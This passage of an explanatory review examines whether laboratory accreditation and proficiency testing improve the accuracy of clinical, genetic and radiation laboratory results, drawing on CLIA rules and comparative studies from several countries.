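# Do Laboratory Accreditation and Proficiency Testing Improve the Accuracy of Results?

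## What do accreditation and proficiency testing check?

Laboratory accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body, after an inspection, that a laboratory is competent to do specified tests. In proficiency testing (PT), also called external quality assessment (EQA), an organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories and scores their results against an answer that the organiser knows in advance or derives from those results. Hospital laboratories and many laboratories that test food, water or radiation undergo both. Regulators and customers rely on both because they believe they make results more accurate.

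Proficiency testing (PT) began in laboratory medicine in the 1940s as a teaching tool, according to the review *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment* (Miller, Jones, Horowitz and Weykamp, 2011). Laboratories then devised their own methods, and portions of the same sample gave different results in different laboratories. PT revealed the disagreement and gave people a reason to standardise. It later became a condition of staying in business.

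### What an inspector looks at

Most accreditation outside the United States is based on two international standards. ISO 15189 applies to medical laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing and calibration laboratories in general, including those that measure lead in paint. An accreditation body sends assessors, who read the written procedures, check the staff's qualifications and training, and ask for proof that the laboratory maintains and calibrates its equipment. They also watch staff at work and check how the laboratory dealt with past mistakes, including poor proficiency testing results. Accreditation covers only the tests listed, so a laboratory may be accredited for glucose but not for vitamin D.

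In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, administers the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). With few exceptions, a laboratory that tests human samples for diagnosis or treatment must hold a CLIA certificate. Laboratories that do only simple "waived" tests, such as urine pregnancy tests, are exempt from most of the rules. Most others choose between inspection by the government and inspection by a private non-profit accreditor that CMS has approved, such as the College of American Pathologists. An "unaccredited" American laboratory has therefore usually been inspected too, so comparing accredited with unaccredited laboratories often means comparing private with government inspection.

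CLIA's requirements for daily work are mostly procedural. According to Health Information & the Law, staff must follow the manufacturer's instructions, run control checks that monitor accuracy and precision, correct any problems and document the corrections. Typical faults are also procedural. For example, a laboratory may have set no limits for room temperature and humidity, or kept no record of retraining staff after a failed PT round. Either fault may or may not have affected results. Inspection relies on the inference that sound staff, instruments and records will produce accurate results, because the inspector does not test patients' blood.

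That is why PT is so important in the American system. MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, a trade magazine article by scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, says CLIA depends on staff qualifications, internal quality control and PT. Of the three, only PT provides an outside check on how the laboratory performs.

CMS checks how often inspections miss serious failings by re-inspecting a sample of accredited laboratories and counting the failings that the private accreditor should have found but missed. In a hypothetical example from the regulations, 200 laboratories are re-inspected and 60 have serious failings. The accreditor had found comparable failings in 22 of the 60 and probably missed them in the other 38, so the "rate of disparity" is 38 in 200, or 19%.

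### One sample, from dispatch to score

Nearly 36,000 US laboratories belonged to approved PT programmes in 2022, according to the American Hospital Association's *Rule would update proficiency testing requirements* (2022). The material they receive typically starts as donated blood. A manufacturer separates the plasma, turns it into serum, filters and concentrates it, adds glucose or enzymes to reach the desired levels, adds preservatives, and often freeze-dries the result. This processing produces thousands of near-identical vials that are stable enough to mail, but it also makes the material rather less like a patient's blood.

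The programme posts a set of vials, usually five. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* (2026), as in force in August 2026, requires the staff who ordinarily do the test to run the vials among the day's patient samples, by the usual method and as many times as they would test a patient sample. If they measure a patient's glucose once, they may not measure the PT vial three times and report the average. They may not discuss results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends a vial elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year.

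The analyst and the laboratory's director then sign a statement that they treated the vials as routine work. In open proficiency testing, as here, they know which vials are the test. In blind proficiency testing, the organiser disguises the sample as an ordinary one. The signed statement is the main safeguard in open testing, but an inspector can also check the instrument's records to see, for example, whether a vial was run three times.

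After the deadline, the programme sets the assigned value (the US rules call it the target value), which it treats as correct. It marks each result as inside or outside a permitted distance from that value and reports the scores to the laboratory and the government within 60 days. A laboratory with a faulty method can therefore go on using it to produce patients' results for another two months.

A laboratory that fails a proficiency test (PT) must look for the cause. Jones and Weykamp's list of possible causes includes clots in the tubing, bad reagents, a misplaced decimal point on the PT report form, and a vial that spoiled in transit. Some of these problems would not have affected patients.

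### The American pass rule

For routine chemistry, which includes glucose, a programme must send at least five samples per round and hold at least three rounds a year. For each substance, the laboratory needs at least 80% of its results within the limits, or four out of five samples. Under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* (2026), a round below 80% is "unsatisfactory", and results that arrive late score zero. Two unsatisfactory rounds in a row, or two out of three, make the performance "unsuccessful", and legal consequences begin at that point. Blood grouping instead allows no errors, and for Pap smears the programme tests each person who reads the slides.

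After a laboratory's first unsuccessful performance, CMS may order only training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory cannot show that it has tackled the problem, or it has a poor record. Otherwise, CMS can suspend or limit the laboratory's certificate and stop Medicare payments. A suspension lasts at least six months and can end only after the laboratory passes two rounds in a row.

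Under this rule, a laboratory could miss all five glucose samples in one round and one sample in each of the next two, a total of seven out of fifteen for the year, and repeat the pattern every year without ever becoming "unsuccessful". How often the rule identifies a poor laboratory therefore depends partly on how the laboratory's misses are spread across rounds.

The number of samples and rounds has not changed for many years; the Code of Federal Regulations' *Routine chemistry* (2016) has the same five samples and three rounds, but the limits have changed since then. In Federal Register (2022), CMS explained that instruments had become more accurate and precise since the PT rules took effect in 1994, and it issued new limits to match. These took legal effect on 11 July 2024, and CMS (2023) set 1 January 2025 as the date for putting them into practice. The revision also made PT compulsory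 for 29 more substances and dropped five, according to CMS's memorandum to state inspectors, *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024).

The old limit for glucose, which PocketLaw's *Routine chemistry* still reproduces, was 10% or 6 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) either side of the assigned value, whichever was greater. The new limit is 8% or 6 mg/dL. The fixed figure applies below 75 mg/dL, where a percentage would demand more precision than instruments can deliver or doctors need. The limit is 4% for haemoglobin, and 30% or 20 nanograms per decilitre for testosterone. According to the College of American Pathologists' *Final CLIA PT Webinar* (2024), simulations run by the PT programmes led CMS to expect more misses on single samples under the new limits, but no great rise in unsuccessful laboratories. In July 2026 CMS and the CDC asked for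 comments on modernising the CLIA rules, but the request did not change them. PT limits are not among the topics listed in a law firm's summary of the request, Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026).

Regulators set wide limits for passing a proficiency test because they want to identify laboratories that ought to stop testing. Jones and Weykamp warn that meeting these limits does not show that a result is good enough for every clinical use. For example, doctors commonly diagnose diabetes from a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more, but if the assigned value is 126, a laboratory passes with any result from 116 to 136.

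### How a laboratory can agree with its peers and still be wrong

Suppose a blood sample contains exactly 100 mg/dL of glucose, according to a reference method, a slow and highly specific procedure used to check faster ones. A laboratory measures the sample five times and gets 103, 105, 104, 107 and 106. The average is 105, so the laboratory has a *bias*, a consistent error in one direction, of 5 mg/dL, or 5%. The results also show *imprecision*, or scatter around their average. Their standard deviation is about 1.6 mg/dL, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) is 1.5%. Averaging many measurements would reduce the effect of imprecision but not the bias. A patient's sample is usually measured only once, so both affect the result.

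All five results pass when scored against the true figure of 100, since the limits run from 92 to 108. But PT programmes seldom know the true figure. Reference methods are expensive and do not exist for many substances, and the CDC scientists writing in MLO said programmes uncommonly use them to set assigned values. Programmes more often discard outliers and use the average of a *peer group*, the laboratories that share a method or a make of instrument. One vial of glucose may therefore have a dozen assigned values, one for each group.

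The reason for this arrangement is that test samples are often not *commutable*, meaning that they don't behave in every method as a real patient's sample would. Two instruments that agree on patients' blood may therefore disagree on a test sample, because the additives and freeze-drying used to process it affect one instrument's chemistry but not the other's. Jones and Weykamp report that in numerous investigations about half the samples examined were not commutable.

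In a 2009 survey of vitamin D tests, four peer groups averaged 120, 98, 51 and 56 nanograms per millilitre on conventional proficiency testing material, which would have made some of the methods look useless. On fresh-frozen human serum, the same four groups averaged 24, 26, 30 and 26, and the group with the highest average on the conventional material now had the lowest. The conventional material had caused nearly all of the apparent disagreement.

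Peer groups are a sensible solution, since laboratories with the same instrument should have the same distortion, but they also hide genuine errors that the whole group shares. Suppose a vial truly contains 100 mg/dL and the laboratories using analyser A average 110. The assigned value for that group is then 110, and the limits run from about 101 to 119. The average of 110 could have at least two causes, the distortion or a genuine shared error. The table shows both cases, along with a laboratory that has noticed a problem and corrected it.

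| Situation | Result on the PT vial (true value 100) | Result on a patient (true value 100) | PT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vial is not commutable and reads high on analyser A | 110 | 100 | Pass |
| The manufacturer's calibrator makes every result 10% too high | 110 | 110 | Pass |
| Same faulty calibrator, but one laboratory has corrected for it | 100 | 100 | Fail |

The laboratories in the top two rows have identical scores, but one of them misreports every patient's result. Someone with a true fasting glucose of 116 gets a result of about 128, which is in the diabetic range. Jones and Weykamp note that agreement with a peer group may miss a manufacturer's error when it affects all the calibrators in a region. The bottom row is also realistic, because laboratories do adjust one instrument to agree with another. Where commutability is unknown, the review advises them to undo the adjustment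 before they report a PT result, so the organiser receives a different number from the one the laboratory would give a doctor.

Proficiency testing (PT) programmes can avoid this problem by sending unprocessed or minimally processed human samples and scoring every laboratory against one reference value. The College of American Pathologists has done this for a limited number of substances. CLIA permits it but does not require it. Such programmes are rare because suitable serum is hard to collect in quantity, has to be shipped frozen, and needs costly reference measurements. The interpretation of any study that uses PT scores therefore depends heavily on whether the assigned value came from a reference method or from the results of peer laboratories.

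### What a study can measure

PT scores are the weakest outcome that researchers use, and also the most plentiful. Programmes produce them by the hundred thousand, and comparing them costs researchers almost nothing. However, staff know the samples are tests, the material is often unlike blood, and programmes often grade results against the average of the laboratory's peers.

Accuracy on routine samples, those from patients or customers, is better evidence. Researchers measure it by also sending portions of patients' samples to a reference laboratory, or by submitting disguised samples whose content they know. Both methods are laborious, and far fewer studies use them.

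Harm or benefit to patients is the outcome that matters most, but it is also the hardest to attribute to a laboratory. A glucose result that is 10% too high does not affect a patient whose true level is 80, but it may lead to treatment for a patient whose true level is 116. The effect also depends on the doctor, who may repeat the test or ignore the result.

PT also covers only the analysis, in which an instrument measures the sample. PT samples arrive labelled and stable, but a blood sample in routine work may come from the wrong patient, or stand for hours while its cells use up glucose, so that even a perfect analyser reports a glucose level that is too low. After the analysis, the result may go to the wrong doctor, or the right doctor may overlook it. Some EQA schemes cover these steps, but the scores that CLIA requires do not. Inspections cover more than PT does, since ISO 15189 applies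 to collection and reporting as well as to analysis.

### Being better and becoming better

Suppose that accredited laboratories get 95% of their PT results right and unaccredited ones get 90%. This would show that accredited laboratories are better, at least on test samples, but not that accreditation made them better. Large hospitals have newer instruments, more specialised staff and more money, and they are also more likely to seek accreditation, so the accredited laboratories may have scored 95% even before they were inspected. This kind of difference between the groups is called *confounding*, and it produces a gap that can be mistaken for an effect of accreditation.

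Following laboratories over time removes some of this difficulty but adds others. Instruments improve at all laboratories, so scores may rise after accreditation but not because of it. Average scores can also rise through *attrition*, the departure of poor performers. A US laboratory that keeps failing a test can give up its certification for that test and stop offering it, which raises the average even if none of the remaining laboratories has improved. Patients may still be better off because fewer of them get results from a bad laboratory, but the higher average doesn't show that the scheme taught the remaining laboratories to do better.

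To attribute an improvement to accreditation, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. The usual approach is to compare the change in newly accredited laboratories with the change over the same months in similar laboratories that did not seek accreditation. A better approach is to choose at random which laboratories go through accreditation first. The same requirement applies to PT, and it is not new. The CDC-sponsored *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) considered the evidence for PT's effectiveness as part of its first task, twenty years after Congress made PT compulsory.

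## Do accredited clinical laboratories make fewer errors?

Accredited laboratories usually do better in proficiency testing (PT) than unaccredited ones. In American data from the early 1990s, they had about half as many unacceptable chemistry results, and in Korean data from 2010 to 2013, their glucose results were about a third closer to their peers' average. The gap tends to shrink when researchers compare laboratories of the same type, and on some tests it disappears.

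### American laboratories, 1986 to 1994

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) runs both a PT programme and an accreditation programme. Laboratories can join the PT programme without joining the accreditation programme, so CAP can compare accredited and unaccredited laboratories on the same samples. *The Validity of Proficiency Testing* (Lawson, Tholen and colleagues, 1995) reviews several years of these comparisons.

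In 1986, 10.7% of the 4,675 unaccredited laboratories had at least one unacceptable glucose result, compared with 5.8% of the 3,043 accredited ones. The gaps were similar in proportion for potassium (5.6% and 3.1%) and phosphorus (15.2% and 8.4%). The gap was proportionally smallest for aspartate aminotransferase (AST), an enzyme that doctors use to detect liver damage. Of the four tests, AST also had the highest share of laboratories with an unacceptable result in both groups (30.0% and 27.1%).

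The outcome for 1991 to 1994 was the percentage of all results outside the federal limits. A laboratory counted as accredited in the year of its CAP inspection and the two years after.

| Unacceptable results | Unaccredited, 1991 | Accredited, 1991 | Unaccredited, 1994 | Accredited, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.62% | 1.36% | 1.71% | 0.74% |
| Bacteriology | 7.60% | 4.37% | 4.52% | 2.94% |
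| Immunology, numerical results | 3.10% | 2.01% | 2.83% | 1.50% |
| Immunology, results in categories | 1.32% | 0.96% | 1.01% | 0.74% |

In chemistry, accredited laboratories had about ten fewer misses per thousand results than unaccredited ones in 1994. Both groups improved over the four years, so most of the improvement must have a cause other than accreditation. In the bacteriology comparison, the number of unaccredited laboratories also fell from 3,012 to 2,106, while the number of accredited ones rose slightly, from 2,562 to 2,679. Some of the unaccredited group's improvement may therefore be due to weaker laboratories leaving it.

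The two groups' typical results were closer than the percentages suggest. Lawson and colleagues found that in 1994 the average error in chemistry results was 34.8% of the permitted limit in unaccredited laboratories and 29.2% in accredited ones. The limit for glucose was then 10%, so errors of that size would put a glucose result about 3.5% from the assigned value at an unaccredited laboratory and 2.9% at an accredited one. For a patient at the diabetic threshold of 126 mg/dL, the difference is less than 1 mg/dL.

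A difference that small can still double the number of failures, because only the largest errors count. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the assigned value, average errors of 34.8% and 29.2% of the limit would put roughly 2.2% and 0.6% of results outside it, compared with the actual 1.71% and 0.74%. Slightly less scatter would therefore be enough to produce the gap, even if both groups made gross errors equally often.

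In the 1990 comparison, the difference between accredited and unaccredited laboratories depended heavily on the kind of laboratory. The comparison used an index that combined results on ten chemistry tests over three years, with lower scores for better performance. The index penalised large bias and poor precision but not small deviations. CAP calculated four versions of it, using two sets of tests and two weightings. Across all laboratories, the accredited group did better on every version. On the first, it scored 58.1 and the unaccredited group scored 68.2.

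Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, however, none of the four versions showed a significant difference. The first gave 70.6 for 288 accredited laboratories and 73.1 for 932 unaccredited ones. A shortage of laboratories is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same index showed a clear gap among independent laboratories (55.3 and 69.6) with only 146 in one group and 243 in the other. In hospitals with 100 beds or more, accredited laboratories did better on nearly every version, although CAP marked some differences as significant with a p-value as high as 0.10. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups do not really differ. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.)

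Small hospitals scored poorly whether or not they were accredited, and they made up about 37% of the unaccredited group but only 12% of the accredited one, which exaggerates the overall gap. Averaging the gaps within each type of laboratory, weighted by the number of laboratories, reduces the difference on the first version from 10.1 points to about 5.4. The difference also shrinks by about half on the other three versions. The remaining half could be due to accreditation or to differences that bed numbers do not capture.

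Lawson and colleagues wrote that the comparisons were not designed to find the cause of the better performance. The possible reasons they listed were the laboratory's director, general attention to quality and documentation, adherence to CAP's checklist, and CAP's requirement that accredited laboratories deal with failures in proficiency testing. Any improvement from that requirement would be an effect of accreditation, but a good director could produce high scores with or without an inspection.

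### Korean hospitals of the same type

Another problem with American comparisons is that the control group has seldom gone uninspected, because the government or another accreditor has usually inspected the laboratories that CAP has not. *Effect of Accreditation on Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests in Medical Laboratories* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2017) compares accredited and unaccredited laboratories in Korea, which had a private accreditation programme and no national regulatory standards for clinical laboratories in the years studied. The comparison is therefore closer to one between inspected and uninspected laboratories. It uses results from the national external quality assessment scheme for 19 routine chemistry tests from 2010 to 2013. The 2013 data came from up to 265 accredited laboratories and 1,008 unaccredited ones.

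Their outcome was the variance index score, which expresses a laboratory's distance from its peers on a scale that allows for how hard each test is:

score = (percentage difference from the designated value ÷ chosen coefficient of variation) × 100

The organiser discards results more than two standard deviations from the peer-group average, then averages the rest to get the designated value. The chosen coefficient of variation is a fixed percentage for each test, which the Korean scheme took from a 1971 British scheme. The score runs from 0, for exact agreement with the peer average, to 400. For example, if the peers average 100 mg/dL of glucose, a laboratory reports 104, and the chosen coefficient is 8%, the difference is 4% and the score is 4 ÷ 8 × 100, or 50.

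For glucose in 2013, the average score was 22.5 in accredited laboratories, about 35% lower than the 34.8 in unaccredited ones. With a coefficient of 8%, those scores would correspond to results 1.8% and 2.8% from the peer average. The typical difference is again small, about 1 mg/dL at a glucose level of 100 mg/dL. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme values, so they give little indication of how many laboratories in either group were badly wrong.

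Accredited laboratories did better in all 76 comparisons (19 tests in each of four years), and no p-value was above 0.0002. Chance is an implausible explanation for these results, even though the comparisons are not independent because mostly the same laboratories appear in all of them.

Confounding is much more plausible. In 2013, 221 of the 265 accredited laboratories were in general hospitals, which the study defined as having 100 beds or more, compared with only 135 of the 1,008 unaccredited ones. Almost all the other unaccredited laboratories were in smaller hospitals and clinics. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within general hospitals. The table shows some of the scores.

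| Test and year | Accredited, all types | Unaccredited, all types | Accredited, general hospitals | Unaccredited, general hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, 2013 | 22.5 | 34.8 | 22.1 | 34.5 |
| Triglyceride, 2013 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 29.4 | 47.9 |
| Urea nitrogen, 2013 | 42.4 | 68.4 | 42.3 | 59.7 |
| AST, 2012 | 27.8 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 30.8 |
| Albumin, 2012 | 36.3 | 45.2 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Total bilirubin, 2012 | 26.9 | 33.7 | 26.8 | 27.5 |

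The glucose gap hardly changed. Unaccredited general hospitals were no closer to their peers than clinics with fewer than 30 beds, which averaged 33.2, so hospital type cannot explain why accredited laboratories did better on glucose. The gap for albumin, a blood protein, fell from 8.9 points to 1.8.

Accredited general hospitals still had the better average in all 76 comparisons, but in 14 the difference was no longer significant. These included albumin in 2011 and 2012, and AST and bilirubin from 2010 to 2012. A real difference is harder to detect with fewer laboratories, but this is only part of the reason, because the gap had also shrunk in most of the 14. All three tests showed a significant gap again in 2013, and it is not clear why.

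Jang and colleagues restricted the comparison to rule out differences in staff, equipment, supplies and facilities. The restriction does avoid comparing large hospitals with small clinics. But a local hospital with 100 beds and a university hospital with 2,000 are both general hospitals, and the study did not compare their budgets, workloads, staff or the age of their instruments.

The score is also a narrower measure than the accuracy in the paper's title, because it relies on a peer average. The Korean results show that accredited laboratories agree more closely with others using the same method. Closer agreement is useful because it means less scatter and fewer errors peculiar to one laboratory, but it is not evidence about errors that the whole group shares.

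### Tests with a definite right answer

Blood grouping and genetic testing avoid this difficulty because the correct answer does not depend on the average of other laboratories' results. In *Evidence for the positive impact of ISO 9001 and ISO 15189*, Buchta, Coucke and colleagues analysed more than 52,000 results that 167 laboratories reported to an Austrian blood-group scheme between 1999 and 2017. Laboratories with a recognised quality system got 0.7% of results wrong, compared with 1.4% for those without one. Transfusion services, which specialise in this work, had a lower error rate (0.9%) than hospital and independent laboratories (1.2%).

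The Austrian figures are less direct evidence about accreditation than they seem, because the first group includes laboratories with ISO 9001 certification. ISO 9001 is a management standard for organisations of any kind, and an audit against it does not establish that a laboratory is technically competent to group blood. The figures do not show whether laboratories with ISO 15189 accreditation did better than those with ISO 9001 alone.

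The evidence from cancer testing is more mixed. Some cancer drugs work only in patients whose tumours carry a particular mutation, or lack one, so a laboratory's error can lead to the wrong treatment. Lung cancer patients need a mutation in the gene *EGFR* to receive one class of drug, and colorectal cancer patients need unmutated *KRAS* and *NRAS* genes to receive another. *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality* (Tack, Schuuring and colleagues, 2018) compared accredited and unaccredited laboratories in schemes that the European Society of Pathology ran for these genes plus two others, *ALK* and *ROS1*. The data covered 2010 to 2016 for colorectal cancer and 2012 to 2016 for lung cancer.

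An analysis error means the laboratory reported the wrong answer, while a technical failure means it could not reach a conclusive one. For *EGFR*, accredited laboratories had a 45% lower rate of analysis errors (p = 0.002) and were more likely to achieve a successful score of at least 90% (p = 0.018). In the colorectal scheme, which tested *KRAS* and later *NRAS*, their rate of analysis errors was 34% lower (p = 0.054), and the evidence for a difference in successful scores was weaker still. Analysis error rates did not differ significantly for either kind of *ALK* or *ROS1* test.

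Technical failures followed no consistent pattern. Accredited laboratories had more than twice the rate of failures on one *ROS1* test, in which staff look for fluorescent probes under a microscope, and 85% more in the colorectal scheme. They had 79% fewer on an *ALK* test that uses antibody staining. Tack and colleagues interpreted the *ROS1* result as a sign that accredited laboratories were cautious and declined to report answers they doubted. Such caution would benefit patients if it prevented wrong answers, but there is no sign that it did, because accredited laboratories did not make significantly fewer analysis errors on the same test.

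The main results contain 20 straightforward comparisons between accredited and unaccredited laboratories. If accreditation made no difference, we would expect about one of the 20 to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Five did, but two of those favored unaccredited laboratories. A strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025, and only the result for *EGFR* analysis errors meets it. But accredited laboratories had the lower estimated rate of analysis errors in all seven comparisons that measured it. Many of the same laboratories appear in several of these comparisons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate studies would be. Accredited laboratories seem likely to be modestly better at avoiding wrong answers, but the size of the advantage for any one gene is very uncertain.

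Tack and colleagues also argued that accreditation helps most when a test is new. In 2013 and 2014, soon after laboratories began testing *NRAS*, accredited ones had about half the rate of analysis errors (p = 0.023). Among laboratories that tested both *KRAS* and *NRAS* from 2013 to 2016, the rate was 38% lower in accredited ones (p = 0.080). Tack and colleagues describe this as an effect that disappears with time. But the difference between a reduction of about 50% and one of 38% is small for data this noisy, and a p-value rising above 0.05 does not show that the effect changed.

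In the colorectal data for 2012 to 2014, the number of years a laboratory had been accredited made no significant difference to its score (p = 0.152) or its analysis errors (p = 0.871). This is evidence against gradual improvement under accreditation, since laboratories accredited for longer should then make fewer errors. The result is equally compatible with a one-off improvement while a laboratory prepares for its first inspection and with good laboratories having been good before they applied.

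In the colorectal scheme, error rates were more clearly related to testing volume than to accreditation. Tack and colleagues grouped laboratories by the number of *KRAS* samples they tested each year, and the rate of analysis errors fell by 28% with each higher-volume group (p < 0.001). University and research laboratories also did better on some tests, but they were about equally likely to be accredited or unaccredited, so this difference does not explain the accreditation results.

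Two later surveys of laboratories in cancer-testing schemes examined why accredited laboratories score better. *Causes behind error rates for predictive biomarker testing* found that accredited laboratories had fewer problems with reagents, the chemicals that a test uses, and that reagent problems lowered scores. It suggests that accredited laboratories have fewer of these problems because their staff follow written procedures. This is the most concrete account of how accreditation might prevent errors, although a well-run laboratory could have good procedures without it. *Managing Deviating EQA Results* found that accredited and unaccredited laboratories did not differ significantly in how they reviewed poor results, though accredited ones took longer. It concluded that the reasons for accredited laboratories' better scores needed more research.

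A more recent study, *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing for HLA-B\*58:01 Allele in Shanghai* (Quan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no difference between accredited and unaccredited laboratories. HLA-B\*58:01 is a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of a life-threatening skin reaction to allopurinol, a common gout drug. Laboratories received five samples of cultured cells in each of four rounds in 2023 and 2024, and reported each sample as positive or negative. In the first round, five of the six accredited laboratories and nine of the eleven unaccredited ones got all five samples right.

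A comparison this small could have detected only a very large difference. Even if all six accredited laboratories had made no mistakes, at least six of the eleven others would have had to make one for the researchers' statistical test to give a p-value below 0.05. The later rounds had more laboratories but almost no errors. All 16 participants got full marks in the second round, as did all 33 in the fourth. In the third, 33 of 34 did, and the exception was unaccredited. The paper's counts of unaccredited laboratories do not add up in the second and fourth rounds, but this does not affect the comparison because no laboratory made a mistake in either.

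The 2024 samples may also have been easier than the 2023 ones, since the weakest positive sample contained ten times as many cells per millilitre. When nearly every laboratory scores 100%, the results cannot distinguish good laboratories from adequate ones, so they cannot show whether accreditation has any effect.

Quan and colleagues put more weight on experience. In the first round, all 13 laboratories that had taken part before got full marks, compared with one of the four newcomers. But in the third round, the next with a large intake, at least 14 of the 15 newcomers got full marks. The apparent advantage of experience therefore rests on three newcomers' mistakes in 2023. One of the three had contaminated its samples, and another had used an unapproved kit that was not sensitive enough.

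### Volunteers and visible tests

These comparisons all use open PT scores, but two others cover different outcomes. Controllab's *Impact of Laboratory Accreditation on the Performance of Quality Indicators* compared Brazilian laboratories on several measures in 2022 and 2023, using sigma values, where higher means fewer failures. For PT, laboratories accredited by the national pathology society scored 3.7, those with other accreditation 3.6, and unaccredited ones 3.4. On the usual conversion, these correspond to failure rates of about 1.4%, 1.8% and 2.9%, a gap much like CAP's in chemistry. All three groups scored 5.2 for incorrect reports, which are closer to what patients experience.

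The Brazilian result is only weak evidence that accreditation fails to reduce incorrect reports. Controllab published no sample sizes or significance tests, and laboratories submitted their own figures, so those that look harder for mistakes will report more. The other outcome was how reliably laboratories tell doctors about critical values, which are results so abnormal that the patient may be in immediate danger. In China, the *National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories* found no significant difference in this between accredited laboratories and the rest. Most laboratories reported no failures for urgent patients, so neither group could do much better than the other.

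Several organisations behind these studies had an interest in the results. CAP sells the accreditation that it evaluated, the Korean accreditor supplied part of Jang and colleagues' data, and two of the Brazilian authors belonged to the society whose accredited laboratories performed best. An accreditor has less reason to publish a comparison in which its own laboratories do no better. That does not make the published figures wrong, and the Korean tables include the comparisons in which the gap disappeared.

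A more basic difficulty is that laboratories, or the hospitals that own them, generally chose to seek accreditation, so accredited laboratories may already have been more careful. CAP also ran a voluntary service, with no accreditation inspection, in which laboratories pooled their internal quality-control results. Lawson and colleagues found that participants had smaller total errors in PT for glucose (4.4% against 5.4%), potassium and AST, though not for phosphorus. The service may have helped laboratories to improve, but the same pattern would appear if careful laboratories simply signed up for more programmes.

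Laboratories also tend to rank about the same from year to year. From 1988 to 1990, 6.4% of laboratories in CAP's blood-cell and immunology tests were in the worst quarter three years running, four times the share expected by chance. Good laboratories that volunteered for accreditation would therefore probably have kept outscoring the rest for years, even if the inspection had changed nothing.

Accreditation might also raise open PT scores without making routine work more accurate. Staff in CAP-accredited laboratories have another reason to take extra care with PT samples, because the accreditor requires them to address every PT failure.

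## Do accredited food, environmental and radiation laboratories do better?

Outside medicine, accredited laboratories do not consistently do better in proficiency testing (PT) than unaccredited ones. The American and Korean comparisons of clinical laboratories usually favoured the accredited ones, but most comparisons of food, water and radiation laboratories have found little or no difference in typical results. Where accredited laboratories do better, it is mostly by getting fewer results badly wrong.

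### Naturally radioactive materials

In 2022 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Greek Atomic Energy Commission (EEAE) sent laboratories portions of phosphate ore and of phosphogypsum, a by-product of fertiliser manufacture that is also used in buildings. Both materials contain uranium, thorium and the radioactive elements these decay into. *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization of NORM* (Karfopoulos, Domingos and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results from 31 laboratories in 21 countries. Nineteen were accredited for gamma spectrometry, the main method, and twelve were not.

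They scored each result for trueness, meaning its distance from the assigned value, which was an average of the more reliable participants' results. For radium-226 in the ore, the assigned value was 539 becquerels (atomic decays per second) per kilogram, and anything from 353 to 725 was acceptable. They also scored "precision", meaning here whether the laboratory had estimated its own uncertainty realistically. If two laboratories both report 600, one with an uncertainty of 50 and the other 10, both results are acceptably true, but the second laboratory gets a warning for precision because its result is further from 539 than its stated uncertainty can easily explain.

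| Share of results | Ore, accredited | Ore, unaccredited | Phosphogypsum, accredited | Phosphogypsum, unaccredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable trueness | 87% | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| Unacceptable trueness | 6% | 14% | 10% | 22% |
| Acceptable precision | 54% | 71% | 55% | 64% |

Accredited and unaccredited laboratories were about equally likely to get close to the assigned value, but the unaccredited ones were better at judging their own uncertainty. There were about 228 results for the ore and 213 for the phosphogypsum. If all the results were independent, chance would produce a precision gap as large as 17 points about once in a hundred exercises, and one as large as nine points about once in five. But each laboratory supplied about seven results per material, and a laboratory that understates its uncertainty for lead will probably do the same for thorium. If results from the same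 laboratory had a correlation of 0.3, even the 17-point gap would arise by chance about one time in eight. By the same calculation, accredited laboratories could have a real advantage in trueness of nearly 20 points, so the exercise is weak evidence for or against a benefit from accreditation.

Karfopoulos and colleagues also counted the laboratories whose results were all accurate, judging accuracy by trueness and precision together. Three of the 19 accredited laboratories met this standard, compared with six of the 12 unaccredited ones (p = 0.06 by Fisher's exact test). This measure favours laboratories that report few elements, since they have fewer chances to make a mistake. The researchers suggested that accreditation might have made some laboratories complacent, or that the unaccredited ones were more careful or more experienced, but they could not tell from their questionnaire whether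 either explanation was right.

In the table's middle row, by contrast, unaccredited laboratories had about twice the share of unacceptable results that accredited ones had on both materials. When accredited laboratories missed, their results were more often close enough to receive only a warning. A few laboratories could have caused this difference. One participant, for example, reported 10,850 becquerels per kilogram of uranium-238 in the ore when the assigned value was 550, probably because it used the wrong units.

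Some of the errors came from steps that an inspector could have checked. Most laboratories measured radium through the decay products of radon, the gas that radium turns into. They had to seal the sample in a container and wait for those products to build up, and the result would be too low if radon leaked out. Only five of the 31 laboratories confirmed that they had tested their containers for leaks, so at least 14 of the 19 accredited ones did not confirm it.

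The scores also did not reveal an error shared by most of the laboratories that reported thorium-232 in the phosphogypsum. Two laboratories measured it directly, and both got 5.6 becquerels per kilogram. Ten others inferred it from thorium's decay products, which is unreliable in a chemically processed material, and their results were much too high. The assigned value was 24.8, and the organisers did not mark any laboratory's thorium-232 result as unacceptable.

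### Food and water

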